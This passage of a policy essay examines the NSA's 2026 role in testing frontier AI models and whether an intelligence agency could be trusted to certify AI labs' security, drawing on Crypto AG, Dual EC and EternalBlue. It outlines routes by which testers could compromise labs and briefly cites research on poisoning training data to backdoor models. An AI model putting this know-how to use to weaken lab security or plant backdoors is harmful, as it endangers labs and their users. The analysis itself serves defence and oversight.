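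Dual EC would not have qualified for review under the VEP's 2010 rules. These covered only flaws that were newly discovered and not publicly known, and Microsoft researchers had described the trapdoor in 2007. More generally, the VEP deals with flaws that agencies find rather than flaws they design.

### What separates the good outcomes from the bad

Agencies have behaved best when their own side used the product and an enemy could exploit the same flaw. This was true of the hash algorithm, the Windows certificates and Huawei's equipment in Britain. Crypto AG is the clearest contrast, because the CIA and the BND mostly sold weak machines to other countries and originally reserved secure ones for their allies.

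But an agency's dependence on a product does not guarantee that the agency will help secure it. The American government used Windows throughout the years when the NSA was using EternalBlue. The tool was probably too valuable to give up, and the agency could hope that nobody else would find the flaw. The Defense Department also used Dual EC in its own equipment. If the NSA held the trapdoor value, this sacrificed little security, because an agency has little need to fix a NOBUS ("nobody but us") backdoor to protect its own side.

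DES falls in between. American banks and civilian agencies relied on it, but the government did not use it for classified information. The NSA could therefore accept a key long enough to stop criminals but short enough for a wealthy government to break.

Publication helped in a different way, by letting outsiders check the work later. Kostyuk and Landau think public review before approval is a large part of why approved cryptographic standards rarely fail. Researchers studying the published designs eventually confirmed that the DES tables were safe and found the trapdoor in Dual EC, while Crypto AG's customers had only a sealed machine and its manual. Publication did not stop NIST from approving Dual EC, though, and outsiders took 13 years to learn why the DES tables were safe.

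These cases are also not a fair sample of what agencies do. An agency can announce a flaw that it reports, as the NSA did in 2020, but if it keeps a flaw secret, outsiders usually learn about it only through a leak or theft. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the 2020 disclosure or EternalBlue is more typical.

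## What the NSA does with frontier AI companies in 2026

The NSA now tests some of the most capable American AI models before their makers release them. The government has also told the agency to help AI companies keep foreign spies out. The NSA does not certify that any of these companies is secure, although people could easily mistake either job for certification.

Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at breaking into computers. A test would measure how good it is. Advice would cover how a foreign state might steal the model weights and how to make that harder. A certificate would be a statement to everyone else that such a theft would probably fail. The company could cooperate fully with the testers and receive excellent advice, and its weights could still be easy to steal.

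No American agency publicly issues such a certificate. The presidential orders of 2026 do not create one, and neither would the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill now before the Senate. Under the bill, the NSA would share threat intelligence with AI companies in a three-year pilot programme, but taking part would not count as "a certification, endorsement, or regulatory approval". Without that clause, a company might advertise its place in the programme as proof of good security, since the NSA could consider the maturity of applicants' defences when choosing them. The NSA may have secretly judged some companies' defences, but outsiders would have no grounds to trust a company because of a judgement kept secret from them.

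### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.

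A model gets this label for its score on a capability benchmark, and that score doesn't depend on how well the company protects the model's weights.

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a company can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. The company can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government can choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model early to strengthen their defences. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, so the government could see a model well over a month before the public does. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) instead describes the 30 days as coming before wider release.

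The NSA also helps run a new clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where AI companies and infrastructure operators can work with the government to find software flaws and distribute patches. This should get flaws fixed faster, but it also means the NSA may learn about them before patches exist.

Companies that hand over a model have to trust the government to keep it secure. The order requires protections against hackers, disloyal staff and leaks of trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could still make those systems a target. The NSA has already lost control of at least one valuable secret, the hacking tool EternalBlue.

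It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. But the government can still use other powers, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports for Axios that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He adds that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several models, and compares the system to "a secret regulatory regime". He does not name the models or his sources, so outsiders cannot check how often this has happened or why.

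The government finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only the participating companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, know the details. Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* notes that the missing details include how developers must respond. Under the order, the government may test a model for 30 days, but the public does not know what happens if the result is alarming.

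### What CAISI may publish

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body within NIST, already tested AI models for the government. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not require anyone to publish the results, but CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026.

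A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) cited press reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, but did not independently confirm them. Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. But he asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because its work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models and published results help other researchers.

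The government has good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help criminals do the same, and a company that knew the test questions could train its model to do well on them. But neither reason requires hiding everything, since the government could publish a score without the method. If CAISI stops publishing, outsiders will lose their main official source of test results just as the NSA, which publishes much less, takes on more of the testing.

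Budd also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with AI developers, but the text is less clear. It has the director decide which models are covered, but says only that sharing should happen "as appropriate".

### The AI Security Playbook

In June 2025 two Republicans and two Democrats in the US House introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), which would have ordered the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook". The playbook would have identified weaknesses in data centres and AI companies, worked out which components would help a rival most if stolen, and set out ways to detect and stop thieves. FedScoop reported that Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a version in the Senate.

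The bill's sponsors also wanted the NSA to identify any level of security that companies could reach only with substantial government involvement. The NSA would then describe a hypothetical project to build AI in a highly secure government environment, with security clearances for staff and protection for model weights. The bill did not authorise any regulation based on these findings.

Congress instead included a milder version, without much of the original plan, in its annual defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025. The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states.

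| | Playbook bill | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|
| What the NSA must help protect | Advanced AI, including model weights by name | AI technologies in general |
| Contact with companies | Interviews, document reviews and visits to facilities | Voluntary cooperation, if the director wants it |
| Government-run AI project | Describe how one might work | Not mentioned |
| Deadline | Final report within 270 days | None |
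| Form | Must include a public version | Classified or unclassified |

The NSA does not appear to have published this guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (April 2026) describes the duty but mentions no finished document. The agency could have met its obligation with a classified version that only some companies have seen. It did publish more general advice in March. According to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, it covers risks such as poisoned training data and models that reveal the data they learned from. It is unclear whether the NSA counts this advice towards section 6601.

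On 5 June 2026, three days after the executive order, the president gave the NSA a more direct advisory role through National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. He told the agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center to work with industry, alongside other agencies, on protecting data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service expects this could include joint testing and technical support. Joint testing could teach a company a lot about its own defences, but the memorandum does not turn the results into a public assurance.

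Besides the pilot programme, the intelligence bill for 2027 would have the NSA provide a secure test-bed where outside researchers could examine unreleased models with the companies' consent. Researchers could publish their findings except where the NSA needed to protect classified or proprietary information. Another section concerns how AI flaws go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the government's procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose. The bill does not revive the practice of secretly compromising technology that an agency vouches for. In August the Senate Intelligence Committee recommended that the Senate pass it, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Congress has recently passed its intelligence bills as part of the defence act, so these provisions may become law the same way.

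### The NSA as a user of AI models

The NSA also wants to use the models it tests. The June memorandum directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The deputy director did not name the companies taking part in the testing programme. According to press reports, Anthropic engineers helped the NSA deploy Mythos, one of the company's most capable models, for offensive operations. If so, the NSA is a customer of at least one of the companies it advises.

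Testing whether a model can break into computers requires much the same access as using it to break into them. A tester who sees a model find flaws in a particular firewall also learns what the flaws are. The executive order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but any details are presumably in the unpublished framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the NSA is allowed to keep a flaw it discovers during a test and use it against someone else.

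### The cryptography discoveries of autumn 2026

AI companies soon began finding weaknesses that interested the NSA as a codebreaking agency. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

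On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed part of this in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so users will have to switch to different cryptography instead of installing a patch.

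By then the companies had stopped much of this research. Reuters, in a story that appeared as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused it at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied, but the Reuters account is more specific and so probably more reliable. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, cites the New York Times as reporting that the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

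The public first heard about the discoveries on 2 December, and the official message was confusing. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director found no "immediate and widespread threat". But The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that a separate NSA notice on the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

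Both could be true. The separate notice was for owners of classified and military networks, whose information may have to stay secret for decades. The NSA warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted messages to read later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit yet could still expose a message sent today.

The NSA told those owners to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and, according to the companies, does not share the newly found weaknesses. It also told them to remove several methods that are not on its approved list for such networks, including some that commonly protect websites and cryptocurrencies. It did not say any of these methods was weak.

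Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. An executive order from June gives federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2031 to change their digital signatures. The companies know what the weaknesses are, so their haste suggests those deadlines are too late. NIST has since promised a faster timetable.

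No official source has named the affected cryptography. Soghoian, an independent privacy researcher, collected what others had inferred. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's list of methods that someone may have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, the curve Dual EC normally uses, was "broken". Cryptographers call a system broken if any attack on it works faster than it should, even if the attack is too slow to use.

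Anthropic handled another discovery much more openly. On 30 November it published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, after showing it to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. The company thought the results had no practical effect on current systems but reduced long-term confidence in one type of lattice. Outside cryptographers could assess this work, unlike the secret discoveries, and by 4 December they had judged it interesting but not a threat to cryptography in use.

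### The proposed first look

The NSA may want to make its control over this research permanent. According to the Reuters sources, it has shown AI companies proposed rules that would require people in the industry to have American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and would have companies limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers. The NSA is also considering a requirement that it see any significant codebreaking discovery first.

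With a first look, the NSA would learn of an attack on a widely used cipher before its users did, and could exploit it until they found out. Nobody has reported any limit on how long the agency could delay a warning.

These are still proposals. Reuters could not determine whether they would become formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The NSA did not comment. According to Reuters, a government requirement for clearances would be the toughest American restriction on cryptography since the failed controls of the 1990s.

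### The case for giving the NSA this role

The main argument for involving the NSA is that it knows more about breaking codes than anyone else in government. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. That claim is probably right about encryption, since NIST had to rely on the NSA's expertise when it standardised Dual EC. It is less convincing about testing in general, because CAISI has evaluated AI models and CISA has its own red team.

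Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts that the government should decide how companies conduct this research and "who sees what when". He called codebreaking a "huge national security issue" and encryption a special case because of the government's strong interest in it. His support carries some weight because the pause affects his own company, but OpenAI also has reasons to stay on good terms with an agency that tests its models.

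The risk of theft strengthens the case. American intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the theft of unreleased models is the greatest danger to American interests. People who have seen security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic doubt that either company could reliably keep out a state's hackers.

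A pause leaves less finished research to steal but does not protect the models. A thief who copied the weights of an unreleased model could use it to make the same discoveries. The pause would therefore help only briefly unless the companies also improved their security. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

The NSA also eventually warned the public. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies expected, and that all three welcomed the agency's guidance. The public learned there was a problem within about six months of the first private conversations, whereas the NSA reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years before warning Microsoft. However, the companies in this case already knew about the weaknesses and wanted to move quickly, so the NSA could not have kept the weaknesses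 secret by itself.

### The objections

Soghoian told Reuters that the restrictions would fail because foreign companies could do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Anthropic and OpenAI make a similar point in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

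A defender of the pause could reply that it only needs to delay adversaries until people have switched to safer cryptography. That is a reasonable goal, but a pause in the United States delays foreign researchers only if they depend on published or stolen American work. It certainly delays American researchers, who might otherwise find out how serious the weaknesses are and which systems to replace first.

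How much the pause matters depends on how far behind China is. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. On those figures, the company has given up almost two-thirds of its lead in this field. The Cipher Brief cites an older estimate of seven to ten months, which would make the loss between a fifth and a little under a third. Both estimates describe AI models in general, so they are only a rough guide to progress in cryptography.

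The proposed clearances could also drive away some of the people best able to do the work. American AI companies employ experts from many countries, most of whom could not easily get a clearance. One of the sources told Reuters that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own research and forbid them to read it. The companies would have to seek exemptions or give the work to Americans.

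Soghoian also complains that the public has to rely on the NSA for information. In its statement of 3 December, NIST named no affected algorithms and did not seem to address the private discoveries. He understands that the outside experts who know the details have promised secrecy and could lose access if they spoke. The NSA has therefore been the most useful source of technical information, although many cryptographers distrust it. He fears that people who don't know what is wrong will rush to replace everything, which could be expensive and cause failures.

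Officials have a reason not to name a weak cipher, since doing so would tell attackers where to look. But Valsorda made a detailed guess from the NSA's own guidance in only two days, so a capable foreign agency could probably have done the same. The secrecy has probably confused ordinary users more than it has hindered such an agency. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, tried to calm people by explaining that the warnings described a strategic priority, not an emergency.

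Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. The agency employs a very large number of mathematicians, and almost nothing about their achievements since the Second World War is public. He argues that if the NSA found these weaknesses years ago and kept them for its own use, it could have spared everyone a rushed and expensive change by disclosing them. He does not claim that this happened, and no public evidence shows that it did. For classified networks, the NSA does not currently approve any of the methods it told operators to remove, but this could reflect only a preference for larger safety margins.

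## What the cases imply for certifying an AI lab's security

No American agency publicly certifies that an AI lab could protect its model weights from a hostile state. But several groups of researchers want intelligence agencies to test the labs, and customers would probably treat passing an NSA test as certification, even if the NSA did not call it that.

### The cases side by side

EternalBlue, the NSA's tool for attacking Windows, is the clearest example of an agency keeping secret a flaw that someone else then exploited. It belongs in the comparison even though the NSA did not vouch for the flawed code.

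| | Crypto AG | Dual EC | ScreenOS | EternalBlue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people trusted | Cipher machines from a supposedly independent Swiss firm | A random-number standard that NIST published and the NSA supplied | Juniper's firewalls, which had government-backed certificates | Windows |
| Deceived parties | Customer governments and most of the staff | Probably NIST, and users of products that relied on Dual EC | Juniper and its customers | Microsoft and its users, who got no warning for years |
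| Who held the secret | The CIA, the BND, the NSA and a few managers | Probably the NSA | An intruder, probably working for a state | The NSA |
| What users could check | The machine and its output, but not its owner | The whole design, but not whether anyone knew the trapdoor value | The certificates and the version number | Very little without the source code |
| How it came out | Staff and customers found weak ciphers, and leaked histories later revealed the owners | Researchers found the trapdoor in the published design, and leaked documents pointed to intent | Juniper reviewed its code, and outsiders compared the old and new versions | The NSA lost control of the tool and warned Microsoft |
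| Who else exploited it | Britain, Switzerland and several other European countries | Nobody known, with the NSA's points | The intruder, by replacing Juniper's point | The attackers behind WannaCry |

No routine test or certificate revealed the problem in any of these cases. Outsiders were better able to find it when they could study the design, as they could with Dual EC.

If an AI lab's security were tested, the lab could examine its own systems as closely as it liked, but its customers would see only the verdict.

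### Who wants intelligence agencies to test AI labs

One argument for using intelligence agencies is the size of the threat. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) estimates that the most capable states can assign 1,000 people to a top-priority target for several years, with a budget approaching $1 billion. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says no commercial red team can fully simulate such an attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies may also need government help to take some of the strictest measures for protecting their research methods.

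Banerjee and Aarne want teams from the intelligence agencies to try to break into the labs' systems while private specialists try to corrupt the models. The tests would begin with one or two volunteer labs and could become compulsory by the third year for companies with large federal contracts. Their precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a secret exercise in 1997 in which an NSA red team simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The team used only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment, and still found the defences inadequate. The results helped lead to the creation of what became US Cyber Command.

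Mitch and colleagues describe a possible regulator within the Commerce Department. NSA or CISA red teams would test the developers of the riskiest models and report the results to the regulator, which would tell each lab what to improve. This would at least separate the testers from the body that acts on their findings, but the regulator could act only on what the testers reported.

Gekker and colleagues also recommend government-led testing based on real intelligence. They think continuous testing may work better than occasional visits, and cite the American nuclear regulator, which keeps at least two inspectors at every operating reactor. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs and governments, and they disclose that their recommendations could increase its business. Their view that government teams can do better work than commercial ones is more credible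 because it goes against the company's interest.

None of these arguments for government testing draws on Crypto AG or Dual EC. Mitch and colleagues list reasons a lab might refuse a government red team, such as trade secrets and fear of regulation, but not the possibility that the team would keep a flaw for its own use. Gekker and colleagues want auditors to be independent, but mainly because they worry that whoever pays for an audit could influence it.

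The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* raises the same conflict of interest about models secretly trained to favour a particular person or group. It notes that every body now in a position to check for such training, including the NSA, belongs to the executive branch, which has its own reasons to want loyal models. It argues that access that lets an agency check a model also lets the agency influence how the model behaves, and proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress. The same argument applies to testing a lab's defences, though the essay does not discuss such testing or cite Crypto AG or Dual_EC_DRBG.

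The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside could catch a mistake. In *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, Uren (2026) thinks intelligence agencies should help assess models but not control the process, because they lack expertise in areas such as biological weapons. Neither objection depends on the agencies acting in bad faith. Online commenters have compared AI evaluations with Dual EC, but these more formal proposals do not discuss how an agency might repeat what happened there.

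### Four possible routes into a lab

An agency would have at least four ways to compromise a lab that trusted it. There is no public evidence that any agency has done so, and the evidence that one could comes almost entirely from the older cases.

The closest parallel to Crypto AG would be a security supplier that an agency secretly controlled. Many labs want to use confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts the weights only inside an isolated area that the rest of the machine cannot read. Before releasing the decryption key, the lab checks a signed statement from the processor identifying the code it is running. Anyone who can forge that signature can make a compromised machine look safe. According to Gekker and colleagues, even the most advanced of these systems depend on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights, and the hardware maker controls the keys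 by default.

Secretly buying a major chip maker would be hard, but an agency might not need to own one. Motorola, which the NSA did not own, built the agency's cipher into one of Crypto AG's machines. A smaller firm that supplied key storage or monitoring software would be easier to control, and labs might know as little about who owned it as customers knew about who owned Crypto AG.

The second route is a weak requirement in a security standard, as with Dual EC. Suppose a standard limits how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights, and the weights fill one terabyte. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, a thief would need almost three years to copy them, by which time the model would be out of date. A limit of ten gigabytes a day would cut this to 100 days. A drafter could argue, perhaps correctly, that the looser limit is more practical.

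Anyone could do that calculation from the published standard, just as critics of DES could see that its key was short. A weakness more like Dual EC's would depend on a secret, such as a master signing key that the drafter had kept. No finished standard yet exists for defending weights against the most capable states, so nobody has had much chance to sabotage one. Existing rules can also fall short without sabotage. Gekker and colleagues note that FIPS 140-3, the successor to the standard that required the NSA's points, was not explicitly designed to withstand states.

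The third and simplest route is for a red team to find ten ways to reach the weights and report only nine. Gekker and colleagues want red teams in the most demanding tests to have employees' credentials, access to buildings and detailed knowledge of the systems, because a foreign state might obtain all of these. Even if the testers reported everything, they would learn far more than most intruders. They might also learn valuable research methods, which nobody can take back. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that these methods exist in documents, conversations and people's memories.

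EternalBlue is evidence that the NSA has kept flaws secret, and the government openly reserves the right to do so. But neither shows what the agency would do with a flaw in an American lab's security. It is also unclear whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which was designed mainly for flaws in products, would cover a mistake in how one company set up its own network.

The fourth route begins when someone else finds a flaw that the agency kept. A rival could discover it independently or steal the agency's records, which would be especially valuable if they covered several labs. For example, if a rival has a 20 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw each year, it has a 67 per cent chance of finding it within five years. AI tools that search for flaws could raise these odds considerably.

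For now, one more flaw may make little difference, because a capable state probably has other ways into the leading labs. But a flaw left in place would become more dangerous as a lab's security improved, because it might eventually be the only way in.

An intruder might also change a model instead of copying it, as Juniper's intruder replaced a point instead of stealing the trapdoor value. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to put a backdoor in models of several sizes. In another experiment, a filter could not remove the poisoned examples even though the researchers had given it an exact description of the attack.

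### Where the comparison breaks down

In the earlier cases, agencies behaved best when their own side depended on a product and an enemy could exploit the same flaw. Both conditions apply to American labs, because the US government uses their models and would suffer if China stole them. Crypto AG's owners, by contrast, mostly sold weak machines to other countries. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, a web page about the agency's AI security work, gives the centre's goal as defending the nation's technology, although the centre's formal scope is national security systems and defence contractors.

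They also applied to Windows while the NSA was using EternalBlue. But the agency used it against foreign computers, and a flaw in an American lab's defences would be much less useful for spying abroad. An agency might still keep such a flaw secret if it believed nobody else could find it.

The agency also has less need to break into a lab, because it can get much of what a thief would want by asking the lab. DiMolfetta reports that the NSA has been holding extensive discussions with leading developers, and companies already let the government test some models before release.

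A company that permits the NSA to use a model may still withhold the weights, though, and politicians can intervene. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some of the agency's staff lost access to one of Anthropic's models in June 2026. An agency with a secret way in would not have to worry about such decisions, but using it against an American company would be a very serious step.

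Foreign users are in a weaker position, much like Crypto AG's customers. A foreign ministry that uses an American model may send its questions and draft documents to the company's servers. The NSA could truthfully assure the ministry that China would struggle to reach those servers, without mentioning that it could reach them itself. Crypto AG's machines also kept out most eavesdroppers. No public evidence shows that the NSA has used a security test in this way, but the ministry could not tell from a pass whether the agency had.

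Labs outside the United States have even more reason for caution. If a French lab let the NSA test its defences, the agency would have to choose between protecting the lab and gaining access to technology it might want. An alliance would not guarantee the lab's safety, since the NSA read messages from several NATO members that used Crypto AG's machines. The NSA would be especially tempted by a foreign model that could help break encryption. Other countries' agencies would face the same temptation if they tested American labs.

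An AI lab can check its own defences much better than most of Crypto AG's customers could check a cipher. It has the source code, the logs and skilled engineers, and it can hire another red team. It also has AI models that are good at finding flaws. Uren reports that Mozilla found about 270 bugs in Firefox with the help of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and other models. A lab could use its own models to search its systems for any flaws a government team had left out.

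Whether labs will check carefully is less certain. Mitch and colleagues describe how the Defense Department once let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors found that some lacked basic protections, such as requiring more than a password to log in. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives 10 per cent for outside verification to an AI developer that promised security testing with outside help only "where appropriate". It argues that using third parties should not be optional, and adds that a red team gathers evidence about a company's defences but does not prove those defences are good enough.

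A lab that suspected the NSA might hesitate to complain. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the executive branch controls export licences for the labs' chips, enforces competition law and awards large contracts. In 2025, four AI companies signed Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each.

In one respect, labs have more to lose than Crypto AG's customers. Those customers could protect their future messages by replacing a weak machine, but a lab that fixes its security after a model's weights are stolen can't take them back from the attacker.

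### What a pass would mean

A simple calculation shows how much secrecy could weaken a certificate. The numbers are invented because nobody has published error rates for tests of this kind.

Suppose there are 200 labs, of which 100 are secure. An honest assessor passes 95 of the secure labs and mistakenly passes 10 of the insecure ones. Of the 105 labs that pass, 95 are secure, so a customer can be about 90 per cent confident that a lab that passed is secure.

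Now suppose the assessor conceals 30 per cent of the flaws it finds, and each insecure lab has one serious flaw. The assessor finds the flaw in 90 insecure labs but conceals it in 27 of them. Those 27 pass, as do the 10 whose flaws it missed, so 37 insecure labs pass alongside the 95 secure ones. A lab that passes has only a 72 per cent chance of being secure.

| | Honest assessor | Assessor that conceals 30% of flaws |
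|---|---|---|
| Secure labs that pass | 95 | 95 |
| Insecure labs that pass | 10 | 37 |
| Chance that a lab that passed is secure | 90% | 72% |
| Secure labs that fail | 5 | 5 |
| Insecure labs that fail | 90 | 63 |
| Chance that a lab that failed is insecure | 95% | 93% |

If an assessor conceals flaws, a failing result from it is still almost as informative, because concealing flaws does not lead it to fail secure labs more often. Customers could therefore take a bad report from the NSA more seriously than a good one.

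An outsider could not detect the concealment from these results, because an honest but less skilled assessor that missed 37 of the 100 insecure labs would produce the same numbers. The dishonest assessor, however, would know how to get into 27 of the labs it had passed.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The US government claims to disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws it reviews. If an assessor concealed 10 per cent, a lab that passed would have an 83 per cent chance of being secure. But it may be generous to assume that half of the labs are secure against states. If only 20 of the 200 were, a lab that passed would have a 51 per cent chance of being secure with the honest assessor and a 22 per cent chance with the one that concealed 30 per cent.

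Real labs would also have more than one flaw. If each insecure lab had three and the assessor concealed 30 per cent of them at random, it would rarely hide all three, so most of these labs would still fail their first test. They would then fix everything in the report and ask for another test. But about two-thirds of the labs whose flaws the assessor had found would still have at least one unreported flaw. Those labs would be safer from ordinary criminals, but the agency could still break into them.

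A defender of a lab that failed could reply that an agency might also gain from failing a lab, because a bad result could justify putting government staff inside the company, delaying a model or giving a competitor an advantage. Suppose the dishonest assessor also failed 19 of the 95 secure labs that deserved to pass. It would then fail 24 secure labs and 63 insecure ones, so a lab that failed would have only a 72 per cent chance of being insecure.

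A false fail is easier for the lab to challenge than a false pass, which leaves a flaw unmentioned. After a fail, the lab can ask to see the alleged flaw and try to reproduce it, unless the agency classifies its reasons. The lab and the agency could also agree that a flaw exists but disagree about whether it is serious enough to justify a fail.

### Which safeguards would close which route

Publishing the test's methods would mainly help against weak requirements, because outsiders could see what the testers had to examine and what counted as a pass. Juniper's certificates did not cover Dual EC, for example, and a clear public list of what the laboratory had left out might have made customers ask why. But publishing the methods would not stop a tester from keeping a flaw secret.

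Publishing too much detail could help criminals or let a lab prepare for the exact test, as with tests of AI models. Even a bare list of results would show thieves which lab was easiest to rob. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore classify the results and share only anonymous lessons among the companies. But there are so few leading labs that insiders might easily guess which one a lesson came from.

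It would be safer to publish the scope, rules and pass mark in advance, and the findings after the lab has fixed the flaws. Officials can publish useful lessons without exposing anyone. Mitch and colleagues give the example of the NSA and CISA, which in 2023 described common security mistakes their teams had found across many large organisations.

Verifiable parameters, constants whose origin outsiders can check, would have removed the doubt about Dual EC with very little effort. If a system for protecting weights needs a secret master key, several organisations with different interests could each create part of it, so that none of them knows the whole key. Publishing the procedure would not help an attacker.

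Labs can take a similar precaution with their models. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing each saved version of the weights, which would reveal if someone had swapped them later. But a signature would prove only that the lab had approved the file. Someone could have tampered with it before then, as the intruder at Juniper did by changing the code before Juniper released it.

These checks would not reveal who owns a supplier. A lab could reduce the risk from hidden ownership by investigating its suppliers' owners and by requiring hardware from two unrelated makers to release the key. However, the processor running the model must still read the weights, so its maker would remain a possible weak point.

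A contract could entitle the lab to every finding, to stop testers from keeping a flaw secret, but it would be hard to enforce because the lab would not know what was missing. Mitch and colleagues suggest beginning with a "purple team", in which the lab's defenders work openly with the attackers and watch what they do. The lab could also record everything the testers did in a log that the testers could not alter, and compare it with their report. Agencies might refuse to show their best techniques under these conditions, which would make the test safer for the lab but less realistic.

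A lab could also plant some flaws and see whether the testers reported them. If it planted ten, a team that found them all but had a 30 per cent chance of concealing each one would report all ten only about 3 per cent of the time. A missing flaw would not prove dishonesty, because an honest team with a 90 per cent chance of finding each one would report all ten only about a third of the time. An agency could also pass the test by reporting nearly everything and concealing only the flaw it most wanted to use.

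Disclosure deadlines would limit how long a flaw that an agency keeps secret could endanger everyone else. They matter most when a tester finds a flaw in a product that many companies use, because telling only the lab would not protect the others. If a rival has a 20 per cent chance of finding the flaw each year, the chance that it does so before disclosure is about 5 per cent with a three-month deadline and 67 per cent if the flaw is kept secret for five years. The current government process only requires officials to reconsider each secret flaw every year. The agency would lose some intelligence under a deadline, and the deadline would work only if the agency admitted finding the flaw.

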